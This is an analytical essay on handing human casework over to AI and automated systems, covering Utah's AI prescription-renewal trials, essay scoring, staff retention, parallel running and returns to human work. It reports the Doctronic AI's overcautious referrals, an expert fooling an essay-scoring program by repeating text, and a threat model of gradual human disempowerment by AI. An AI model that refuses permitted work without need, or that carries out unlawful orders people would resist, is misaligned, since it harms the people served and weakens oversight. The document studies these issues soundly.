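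The agencies give no specific reason for dropping parallel outcomes analysis. One possible defence is that the old test was too strict. A bank could sensibly prefer an adjusted model that is no more accurate than the original but is easier to explain or cheaper to run. Defaults are also rare in many portfolios, so a small bank might wait years to learn which of two similar models was better.

However, a bank that follows the general advice that remains can miss a decline in accuracy. Suppose a bank accepts any model whose forecasts are within 20 per cent of actual losses. If its original model is usually 5 per cent out and the adjusted one 15 per cent out, the adjusted model passes even though its forecasts are worse. The bank will discover this only if it keeps running the original for comparison, which takes little extra work for a large bank that already has the code and the data.

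The provision for urgent cases is easier to defend. If criminals start using a new scam, a bank that spends six weeks validating a model to detect it may lose more than one that uses the model immediately and limits how many payments it can block. Under the guidance, banks should set such limits or monitor the model more closely, and should explain its weaknesses to the people concerned. The provision's main weakness is that the bank decides what counts as urgent. Queensland Health's board also believed it could not wait. Even in an emergency, a large bank could run the model in shadow for a few hours to find out how many payments it would block.

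The exclusion of generative and agentic AI may be the most important change for banks that want to automate work now done by people. The agencies explain that these technologies are new and changing quickly, and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its own risk management. Detailed advice written in early 2026 might well have been out of date within months. Oddly, though, the guidance applies to a conventional statistical model that scores fraud alerts but not to an AI agent that takes the same alerts, reads the customer's messages and decides whether to close the account, even though the agent has more freedom to act and its errors are harder to predict.

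Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, instead explicitly included methods that use AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. The definition is in Guideline E-23, which it published in September 2025 to take effect in May 2027. The Canadian supervisor also asks institutions to match their effort to the risk, so a risk-based approach does not in itself require supervisors to leave AI out.

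## Handing over in stages and keeping some cases with people

American regulators originally planned to let banks rely on their own models in steps, with a supervisor approving each one. An organisation automating human work can similarly remove human checks gradually.

### The usual sequence

Most staged handovers follow a sequence like the one below. The table assumes an office with 50,000 cases a month, a system that gets 1 per cent of them wrong, and staff who notice four in five of its errors.

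| Stage | New evidence | System errors that take effect each month | Errors that reviewers correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output hidden from staff | How often the system and the staff differ, and which is right | 0 | None needed |
| Output shown as advice | How staff use it | 100 | None |
| Automatic decision, every case reviewed | What happens once the system's decisions take effect | 500 | 400 |
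| Automatic decision, 2% reviewed | Whether the system stays accurate with little supervision | 500 | 8 |
| Sole operation | Complaints and visible failures | 500 | None, unless somebody complains |

Showing the output as advice and reviewing every automatic decision both leave 100 errors uncorrected. Under automatic decisions, however, another 400 people receive a wrong decision and wait for a correction. That may be tolerable if the office can repay them the following week, but not if a patient has already taken the wrong tablets. Reviewing only a sample removes far more protection, because uncorrected errors rise from 100 to 492.

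Automatic decisions also produce evidence that the earlier stages can't. For example, when the system approves loan applicants whom officers would have refused, the lender can see whether they repay, provided reviewers don't reverse the approvals before the money goes out.

An organisation can move different kinds of work through the stages at different times. A benefits agency could automate renewals for people whose circumstances haven't changed while caseworkers go on deciding every case of suspected fraud. But even if the system handled the renewals well, the agency would have almost no evidence of how well it would handle fraud cases.

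### When to move on and when to move back

Exit criteria are the conditions a system must meet before it moves to the next stage. An office might end full review only after one complete year-end and 3,000 independently checked cases without a serious error, including at least 300 from each high-risk group. The office could then use the rule of three to claim a serious error rate below 0.1 per cent overall and below 1 per cent in each high-risk group.

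The person who signs off on a handover should be accountable for the service rather than for delivering the project, and someone outside the project should be able to refuse. The banks' supervisors had that power, while Queensland's payroll board could relax its own criteria. If criteria turn out to be unworkable, the office can change them, but it should record why and collect new evidence, because it is easy to write a test that past results will pass.

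The office also needs to decide what sends the system back a stage. Reasonable triggers include a single error of a kind the office has listed as intolerable, an error rate above a set limit, a new version of the underlying model and a change in the law. Moving back before investigating the cause is safer, because otherwise the errors continue while whoever wants to slow down tries to persuade everyone else.

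If reviewing a decision takes five minutes, returning from sampling to full review of 50,000 cases a month requires about 28 full-time staff. If the office has let them go, it cannot return to full review when the trigger is met.

A fixed end date weakens the test because the stage ends whether or not there is enough evidence. If the office allows three months to collect the 3,000 cases it needs and only 1,800 come in, it moves on anyway. A supplier who finds a fault in the last fortnight has a reason to leave it until after the deadline, and anyone who wants the system running only has to wait. A date does less damage if the system must stay at its present stage, or the old process must resume, when the criteria are not met.

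### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

In 2026, Utah became a test case for this kind of handover. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs a chatbot that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It checks the patient's identity and prescription, asks about side effects and other medicines, then recommends a renewal or passes the request to a doctor. It covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but no controlled substances. The state agreed not to enforce some of its licensing rules against the company during the trial.

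Under Utah's signed contract for AI prescription renewals, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), doctors review every renewal decision for the first 250 patients before the prescription goes to a pharmacy, whatever the drug. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy. They then review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. Early reports described a different rule. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, which relied on Politico, doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, after which the AI would handle that class alone.

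The contract therefore requires much less checking before prescriptions go out than the press reported, and more checking afterwards. Its drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported rule would have meant at least 2,250 prior reviews. With 250 patients and one renewal each, the average class would have about 28 renewals, and finding no errors in 28 renewals can't rule out an error rate of 10 per cent. Even if patients requested all 191 drugs equally often, about 50 would not come up.

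Utah also began at the advice stage, without a silent trial of prescription renewals. In its proposal, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. Those consultations involved treating new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood thinner.

The contract lists the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it doesn't set pass marks or specify an event that would return the system to an earlier phase. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving on, and that the state could modify or cancel the trial if it missed safety benchmarks. Without numbers,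 outsiders can't tell what would count as missing a benchmark.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended about 720 renewals. The reviewing doctor agreed with about 655 of these and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. The AI referred the remaining 280 to a doctor, who considered about 87 of the referrals too cautious. These figures apply the published percentages to 1,000 requests, and the real sample was small.

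The agreement rate on recommended renewals was thus 91 per cent. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also reports that at least one of two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of these cases. The second doctor reviewed cases where the first had wanted more information, but not those where the first had agreed, so the second review could only raise the rate. If Utah had set a pass mark of 95 per cent, Doctronic would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second, so exit criteria need to define how agreement is measured as well as the pass mark.

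Either figure could overstate safety. The doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. They were responding to the AI's recommendation, which can cause automation bias. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might never learn of it. Michigan's caseworkers had a similar problem when they relied on averaged wages.

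The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued in a letter that agreement rates alone can't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Before doctors stop approving renewals in advance, it wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the tool misses clinically important problems.

Doctronic's best reply is its proposal's claim that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that every refill requires reassessment and a clinical decision. The accounts may differ because the board is describing how doctors should work and the company is describing what they often do. None of the contract's listed benchmarks measures how often ordinary renewals go wrong, so the trial may not settle whether the AI is safer than the old process.

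Eleven of the board's 14 members signed that letter, which called for the trial's immediate suspension and complained that nobody had consulted them. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. It later dropped two drugs from the list. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an early status report, recorded no serious safety incidents in roughly the first three months. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and the doctors as posing at most minor-to-moderate risk. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of those measurements for later phases.

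In July, the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In October, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Origo. Fierce Healthcare describes the next phase, the second, as a check of 10 per cent of cases, but the contract calls for a review of every decision.

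The trial's contract was signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. This time limit is fairly safe because Doctronic loses its legal protection when the term ends, which would leave prescription renewals with doctors if the trial were inconclusive.

The system may change between phases, which is a harder problem. After the findings of overcaution, Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. Some of the 87 overcautious referrals would then become renewals, but so might some of the 193 that doctors considered justified. The 91 per cent came from the more cautious version and would not cover these new approvals. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, has warned of such "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a tool after adoption with less scrutiny than it first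 received, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. She also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients.

### Firmer criteria in Utah's later trials

Utah approved three more health trials in October 2026 and set more exact conditions. Nolla Health's app prescribes acne creams and gels. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), the app can advance to the next stage only if it agrees with the reviewing doctors in at least 95 per cent of cases and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients for whom the drug is unsuitable. The state must also approve each advance.

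According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review the AI's acne prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and in weekly checks afterwards for the next 400. They then review at least 10 per cent each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

These criteria are clearer than Doctronic's, but 100 patients is a small test. With one prescription each, an app whose true rate of agreement with doctors is 92 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent. The rule on hard stops is also less strict than it sounds. If only five of the 100 patients have one, an app that misses 40 per cent of such patients would still catch all five about 8 per cent of the time. Nolla could test this more quickly with invented patients who should not receive the drugs.

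FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state is also setting up a network of outside evaluators. In another of the new trials, August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones. This lets Utah move one group of drugs to the next stage without moving them all.

### Essay scoring

Testing organisations have had people and programs assess the same cases for much longer. In 1999, e-rater, a program developed by the testing organisation ETS, replaced one of the two human readers of each essay in the Graduate Management Admission Test, which business schools use. If the program's score and the remaining reader's score differed by more than one point on a six-point scale, another person read the essay.

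The same program, e-rater, had a smaller role in the GRE, a test for applicants to postgraduate courses, where it only checked the human score. The human score stood if e-rater's was close to it. Otherwise, a second person read the essay, and the final score came from the two human scores.

Both tests in effect ran a permanent comparison, and the human reader protected against a weakness that agreement rates can hide. E-rater was trained to predict human scores from measurable features that are found in good essays but can also appear in bad ones. When ETS researchers invited experts to try to fool it, one wrote a few paragraphs, repeated them 37 times and received the top score. High agreement on sincere essays is therefore weaker evidence of how well the scoring would work if candidates knew that no person would read their essays.

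Since December 2023, Texas has used a computer to score the written answers in its state school tests, known as STAAR, and people no longer do most of this work. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that people would rescore about a quarter of the answers. They receive a random sample, the answers the computer scores with low confidence, and those it can't handle, such as answers with a lot of slang or in another language.

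Only the random sample can show how often the computer gives a wrong score with high confidence. If a state sent people only the difficult answers, they could rescore a quarter of the total and the state would still know little about how accurately the computer scored the other three-quarters.

The Texas Education Agency expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers in 2024, down from about 6,000 the year before, and to save $15 million to $20 million a year. To return to full human scoring, it would have to find more than 4,000 additional scorers, though it has recent experience hiring temporary scorers in the thousands.

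### The retained human sample

A retained human sample is a random share of cases that people continue to decide after cutover. The office selects these cases as they arrive, before anyone knows how difficult they are. The people deciding them work from the original evidence and don't see the system's answers. The monthly checks planned for Doctronic don't qualify, because doctors will review renewals the AI has already processed.

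The human decision should normally take effect in these cases. If staff know nobody will act on their answers, they may treat the work as an exercise. As in a parallel run, someone should settle disagreements without knowing which answer is the system's, preferably before the decision goes out.

Suppose the office with 50,000 cases a month retains 2 per cent, or 1,000 cases. If the system is wrong on 1 per cent, the office should expect about 10 errors in the sample. Chance alone will move that number up and down, with a standard deviation of:

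*√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1*

If the error rate doubles to 2 per cent, the expected number of errors a month rises to 20, about three standard deviations above the old average. The office still has to choose how many errors will trigger an investigation. With a threshold of 20, it will have a false alarm only about once in 25 years, but it will miss the doubling in nearly half of all months. It will still catch the doubling within three months about nine times in ten. With a threshold of 17, it will catch the doubling in the first month nearly four times in five, but it will have a false alarm about every three years.

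Smaller declines take longer to find. A rise in the error rate from 1 to 1.2 per cent adds two errors a month to the sample, which is well within ordinary variation and would be only just detectable after a full year. Problems confined to a small group can also go unnoticed. A group that makes up 5 per cent of cases has 50 members in the sample, so if its error rate doubles, the expected number of errors among them rises from a half to one. To detect such a change, the office would need to retain a larger share of that group's cases.

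A 2 per cent sample is enough, though, to detect a large, general decline. At 20 minutes a case, the sample takes 333 hours a month, or about two full-time staff working 150 hours each, not including time spent settling disagreements. Deciding all 50,000 cases would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly 110 staff.

| Share retained | Cases a month | Expected errors at 1% and at 2% | Rise in standard deviations | Staff needed |
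|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 10 and 20 | 3.2 | 2 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 50 and 100 | 7.1 | 11 |
| 25% | 12,500 | 125 and 250 | 11.2 | 28 |
| 100% | 50,000 | 500 and 1,000 | 22.5 | 111 |

A manager who wants only to detect a decline has little reason to pay for more than the first row or two. But if the sample shows that the system has become unsafe and the office switches it off, the two people who found the problem can together decide only about 900 cases a month. The other 49,100 will wait, and another 50,000 will arrive the next month. A share of cases large enough to detect a decline may be far too small to keep the staff needed for going back, and headcount is only one of the conditions for doing so.

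The gap between the staff needed to handle the sample and the staff needed to take back all the work widens as the office grows. How well a sample detects errors depends almost entirely on the number of cases in it, so at 500,000 cases a month the office could keep 0.2 per cent, or 1,000 cases, with people and notice a doubling of errors just as quickly. Two people could still handle the sample, but taking back the work would require about 1,100.

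## What a return to human work requires, and whether a required parallel period protects it

To return to human work, an organisation needs enough staff who can still decide cases unaided. It also needs up-to-date records, a working version of the old software or forms, the legal power to let people decide, and suppliers who still support the old process.

| Requirement | How an organisation loses it | When the loss usually starts |
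|---|---|---|
| Enough staff | People leave and nobody replaces them | When managers announce the change |
| Current skill | Staff stop deciding cases unaided while the rules change | When staff start relying on the system, which may be before cutover |
| Usable records | The new system stores case histories in a form the old software can't load | At cutover |
| A working old system | Nobody enters this year's tax rates | At the first rule change after cutover |
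| Legal authority | A new regulation makes online claims compulsory, or officers lose the power to sign decisions | When the rules change, possibly before cutover |
| Suppliers | The firm that maintained the old software moves its engineers to other work | When the customer gives notice |

The scarcest of these limits how much work people can take back. In the previous section's example, an office with 50,000 cases a month needed about 111 staff to decide them all. Suppose 67 remain a year after it announced the change. They could decide about 30,000 cases a month, but if the office has licences for only 40 users of the old software, the limit is 18,000. Hiring more people would not raise that limit, and the backlog would grow by 32,000 cases a month.

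A full return to human work takes at least as long as its slowest step. If it takes two weeks for the supplier to restore the licences, six months to train new staff and a year to amend a regulation, the return takes a year even if the office starts on everything at once.

Staff numbers can fall a long way before cutover without any redundancies. About 20 per cent of employees leave the Swedish payments company Klarna each year, and it is shrinking by not replacing them, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. At that rate, an office with 111 staff would have 89 left after a 12-month parallel run. If announcing the cutover doubled the rate of departures, the office would have 67. The people who find new jobs most easily would probably leave first, and few newcomers would train for a job that was due to end.

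Suppliers can react even faster. On 3 April 2026, Starbucks told NomadGo, a 30-person company, that it was scrapping the AI tool NomadGo had built to count its stock. Within days, NomadGo had cut the technical team that ran the account, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Why the Starbucks AI inventory tool failed at full scale*. Starbucks didn't tell its baristas for another six weeks. Because Starbucks was abandoning the automated system, losing that team did not hinder its return to manual work. But a firm that maintains an old payroll program has the same reason to reassign its engineers once a customer gives notice.

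### Whether people lose the skill

Skill is harder to measure than headcount. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after getting used to it. The study was of colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark possible growths on the screen.

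Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The date of each examination then determined whether the tool was on or off, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the tool arrived, to give the doctors time to get used to it. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

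Before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) when working without it. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to the tool become less focused and less motivated when it is off.

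There are several other possible explanations, many of which the researchers raise. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382, including those with AI, in the second. The new patients may have differed in ways that the records don't capture, and busier doctors may have spent less time inspecting the bowel, which the researchers had no data on. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, which might partly be chance, since an unusually good quarter is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and these are the adenomas that matter most for preventing cancer.

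With the tool switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients. This was still below their unaided rate before the tool arrived, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The lower rate is consistent with the later patients having fewer adenomas, but also with a loss of skill that the tool only partly made up for.

If the loss of skill is real, it could mislead anyone running a visible parallel comparison. During the second period, the tool appeared to raise detection from 22.4 to 25.3 per cent, but both rates are below the doctors' original 28.4 per cent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this effect may have exaggerated the benefits of AI in some randomised trials. An organisation that plans to show staff the new system's output should therefore measure their unaided performance first.

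A later Norwegian trial was more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without an AI tool, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which does not require a laboratory test:

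| Doctors | Before the tool | With the tool | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases, but the trial does not rule out a moderate fall, of about five percentage points, among the experienced doctors.

The Polish doctors worked unaided on days between AI-assisted ones, while the Norwegian doctors did so after the tool was removed. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may wear off once people stop using the tool. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on it, since it did not improve their results.

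Unaided detection did not decline in a study by Okumura and colleagues, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes as another reassuring sign. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the study lasted three years, long enough for doctors to have improved for other reasons.

All these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, so the studies are weak evidence about people who hand over a task completely and have to resume it two years later, as in a rollback after full cutover.

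### Four returns to human work

Indiana went back to a partly human process less than three years into a ten-year contract under which an IBM-led team processed applications for food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits through call centres, the internet and fax machines. The contract was worth $1.3 billion, according to the Indiana Supreme Court opinion in *State v. International Business Machines Corp* (David, 2016). Applicants complained of long waits and lost documents (Louisville Public Media, 2017). Caseworkers had previously handled whole cases, but the system divided the work into separate tasks and removed face-to-face meetings.

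In July 2009, the state demanded a plan to correct the problems, according to Midpage, a legal research service. In October, the state cancelled the contract and announced a "hybrid" system with more face-to-face contact and local teams to manage cases, eWeek reported. IBM's team had introduced the automated system region by region, so any region still waiting for it would have had offices and caseworkers working in the old way, which probably made the return to human work easier.

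Settling who should pay took much longer. The state and IBM sued each other in 2010. According to Law360's *IBM Wins Battle Over $1.4B Ind. Welfare Contract* (2012), a trial judge ruled for IBM two years later, bringing the state's total debt to the company to $52 million. The judge blamed "misguided government policy and overzealous corporate ambition". The state's Supreme Court then decided that IBM had materially breached the contract and sent the case back for another judge to calculate damages and offsets (David, 2019). In 2019, the court upheld $125 million in direct damages for the state.

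According to Case Clips (2019), a digest of Indiana court decisions, one justice dissented in part, noting that the award depended on treating the hybrid system as "essentially the same" as the one IBM had agreed to deliver, although the hybrid was more expensive. A contract for automation could avoid some of this dispute by stating who pays for a return to human work and how much of the old service the supplier must restore.

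The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision to cut 45 customer service roles before most of the affected staff had left. It had announced the cuts in late July 2025, saying it no longer needed the roles because a new voice bot was sorting incoming calls. The bank claimed the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. Staff told their union that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. The Finance Sector Union's *WIN* reports that the union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

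On 21 August, the bank admitted that its assessment had been wrong and apologised, as Crozier (2025) reported in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. Staff could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. The union says management had not properly considered that the increase in calls would continue for several months. The 45 roles were a small part of a contact-centre workforce that Information Age put at about 2,400, so the bank could keep answering calls while it reconsidered. But Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and had helped test the chatbot's answers before losing her job, chose not to return.

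Klarna's return to human work was smaller than headlines about rehiring suggest. In early 2024, it launched a chatbot that it claimed could do the work of more than 700 agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that cost-cutting had gone too far and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) reports that Klarna began by recruiting two people. Fortune (2025) reports their starting pay as 400 Swedish kronor (about US$41), presumably per hour.

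Klarna had never relied on the chatbot alone. According to heise online's *After AI offensive*, several thousand advisers at outside firms were still helping its customers, and Siemiatkowski wanted to replace them with Klarna's own staff. He still expects the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

Starbucks returned to human work the most quickly. In September 2025, it introduced NomadGo's tool across North America to count milk and drink ingredients with a tablet's camera and sensors. The tool confused similar kinds of milk and missed some items. Nine months into the rollout, Starbucks announced in a staff newsletter that baristas would return to manual counting that same day, according to IBTimes UK's *Starbucks AI Inventory Tool Gets Booted*. Baristas were already counting other goods by hand, so they had the skill and the procedure.

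| Organisation | Time taken to return | Known cost | What it still had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Three months from demanding a correction plan to cancelling the contract, then years in court | A more expensive mixed system, with $125 million awarded in damages | Probably the old process in regions not yet converted |
| Commonwealth Bank | About four weeks | Payments to those who chose to leave | Nearly all its contact-centre staff |
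| Klarna | Began recruiting about 15 months after the chatbot's launch | Pay for the new agents | Several thousand outsourced advisers |
| Starbucks | One day | No published figure | Its baristas and manual counting of other goods |

The quick returns to human work were also simple. A barista can count milk cartons without much training, and the bank had to reverse only 45 job cuts. No organisation in the table had to rebuild a skilled workforce from nothing, so these cases don't show how long that would take.

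Ford's experience suggests that replacing expertise can take years. After its AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations, Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Some had worked for Ford before and others for its suppliers. Ford has not said that it dismissed them all because of AI, so this is not simply a case of rehiring. It shows that an employer may be able to recover skill from other firms, as long as those firms still employ people to do the work.

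Nobody knows how common rehiring is, partly because companies don't always announce it, as the Associated Press's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* explains. Robert Half, a recruitment firm, surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32 per cent said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go because of AI or automation and later rehired for that role. That figure is a share of managers, not of companies or jobs cut, and Robert Half benefits if employers believe they need people back.

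Former staff may also want better terms. Aaj Tak's *AI आया तो नौकरी से निकाल दिया, अब कंपनियां बुला रहीं वापस!* reports a survey by SHL, which sells employment tests. Among workers whom employers had replaced with AI and then asked back, 51 per cent wanted a large pay rise first and 42 per cent wanted a written guarantee of job security. An organisation that plans to rehire in an emergency should therefore budget for higher salaries than it paid before.

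### When keeping the old process is worth the cost

Keeping the old process going is a kind of insurance. Let h be the chance that a serious fault first appears in a given month, L the extra loss if the organisation can't go back when it does, and c the monthly cost of running both processes. Another month is worth paying for while:

*h × L > c*

Suppose a serious fault would cost an office £12 million if the office had dismantled the old process, but £2 million if it could go back. L is the difference, £10 million. If double running costs £200,000 a month, the threshold is 200,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 2 per cent a month. At a monthly risk of 3 per cent, the office spends £200,000 to avoid an expected loss of £300,000, but at 1 per cent the expected loss avoided is only £100,000.

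This assumes that the return would work. If it has only an even chance of working, the benefit halves and the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

The underlying theory comes from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone. They showed that if decision-makers expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for people who don't mind risk. An office that dismantles its old process similarly gives up the chance to return to it if it later learns that it should.

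*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) explains why this chance is hard to keep. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time those effects are clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended preferring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be wrong.

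A fixed parallel period deals badly with this problem because faults keep appearing after it ends. In the example below, the risk is high at first, falls as the office corrects its early mistakes, then rises in the second year when the supplier replaces the underlying model and new pay rules take effect. Each percentage is the chance, estimated at the start, that the first serious fault appears in that month.

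| Months | Monthly risk | Expected loss avoided | Cost of double running | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 5% | £1.5 million | £0.6 million | £0.9 million |
| 4–12 | 1% | £0.9 million | £1.8 million | −£0.9 million |
| 13–24 | 3% | £3.6 million | £2.4 million | £1.2 million |

Stopping the parallel run after three months would produce a net benefit of £0.9 million, and continuing it for two years would produce £1.2 million. A required period of 12 months would produce no net benefit, because the office would pay for the parallel run while the risk is low and could then dismantle the old process just before the risk rises.

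The example also shows a limit of the monthly rule. In month 4, the risk is below 2 per cent, so an office that looked only one month ahead would stop. If it can't restart the old process later, it should compare the cost of all the remaining months with the losses that continuing might prevent, which in this case means it should continue.

In practice the office won't know the risk so precisely, and it will learn little about it from a clean parallel run. If it treats each month as one case, it needs 149 clean months (more than 12 years) to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the monthly risk is below 2 per cent. It would have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as planned changes to the software and the experience of similar offices.

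The result also depends on whose losses are included. If £8 million of the £10 million would fall on claimants who go without benefits, a manager who considers only the office's budget will put L at £2 million. The manager's threshold is then 10 per cent a month, so he or she will stop double running much sooner than the claimants would want.

### The case for a required period

That difference in incentives is a strong argument for making a parallel period compulsory. A manager who voluntarily pays for parallel running has higher costs than a competitor who doesn't, and gets little credit for the failures it prevents. A law that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. It also protects staff who think the system isn't ready, because they can point to a legal duty when a project board wants to hurry.

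A required parallel period gives faults time to appear. If caseworkers had independently checked a few of Michigan's automated fraud findings from the first month, they would have discovered a very high error rate. Other faults appear only at year-end or after an unusual combination of events, so a rule that prevents an organisation from ending the parallel run after a few good weeks will catch more of them.

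A required parallel period also gives the organisation a record of how well people did the work, which it can't obtain after they have gone. If a supplier claims five years later that its system makes fewer mistakes than the old staff did, nobody can check the claim without that record. Staff, patients and claimants can also use the record to challenge a replacement that has made the service worse.

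Most importantly, an organisation can easily refuse the new system while the old process is still running. It carries on as before and loses only what it spent on the trial. It also has more bargaining power, because the supplier knows that the customer can still refuse. After cutover, returning to the old process means finding staff, updating records and explaining the disruption, so even a manager who has lost confidence in the system may keep it.

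### The case against

Opponents can accept all of this and still argue that a compulsory parallel period makes replacement more likely. Once an organisation has a start date, a budget and a planned cutover, employees will reasonably conclude that managers have already decided. Some will leave, and the rest may spend their remaining months teaching the new system, as Sullivan did at the Commonwealth Bank. By the end, the old process may perform badly because its best people have left, which makes the new one look better.

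Spending during the parallel period also changes the choice between the new system and human work. Suppose the system costs £6 million to install and £1 million a year to run, while the human process costs £3 million a year. Over three years each costs £9 million, so there is no financial reason to switch. Once the organisation has spent the £6 million, it compares £3 million for the system with £9 million for the human process. It should ignore money that it can't recover, but doing so makes the system more attractive, even if the parallel run has been disappointing. Managers who also want to justify the original spending will be even harder to persuade to return to human work.

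Competition adds to the pressure. If a bank or hospital group must wait a year while foreign rivals, or firms just outside the rule's scope, use the same technology immediately, it will press the regulator to shorten the period or accept weaker evidence. If the new system is better, the delay also harms the people affected by the old process's continuing mistakes.

Finally, passing the test gives the system an authority that the evidence may not support. A manager can answer later complaints by saying that the system completed its statutory trial, and staff may check its output less carefully because it passed. If the supplier then changes the model, people may keep relying on the approval long after the tested version has been replaced. Without a compulsory test, managers might at least have known that they were taking a risk.

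The bank capital rule is evidence against the most pessimistic version of this argument, because supervisors did not treat approval as a formality. But the banks could wait safely because their old process was a formula they never stopped using. In an office of caseworkers, the wait itself can weaken the old process. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the law covers the old process as well as the new one. A rule that required only a comparison would not have stopped Canada from cutting its pay advisors early.

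### When many organisations replace people at once

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a broader risk in *Gradual Disempowerment*, that people could lose influence if AI gradually takes over their roles in the economy and government, even if no system malfunctions and no AI deliberately seizes power. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. Employers need workers, who can bargain or resign, and governments need taxpayers and officials. Each replacement may make sense for the organisation that chooses it, and organisations that hold back may lose out to competitors.

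A parallel run can't detect this kind of loss, because it compares answers to individual cases. Suppose a benefits agency replaces 1,000 caseworkers with a system that applies the rules equally well. If a later government unlawfully orders the agency to stop paying an unpopular group, the caseworkers might have objected, delayed or told a journalist. The automated system may carry out the order. The parallel run would not have shown this difference, because nobody gave such an order while it was under way.

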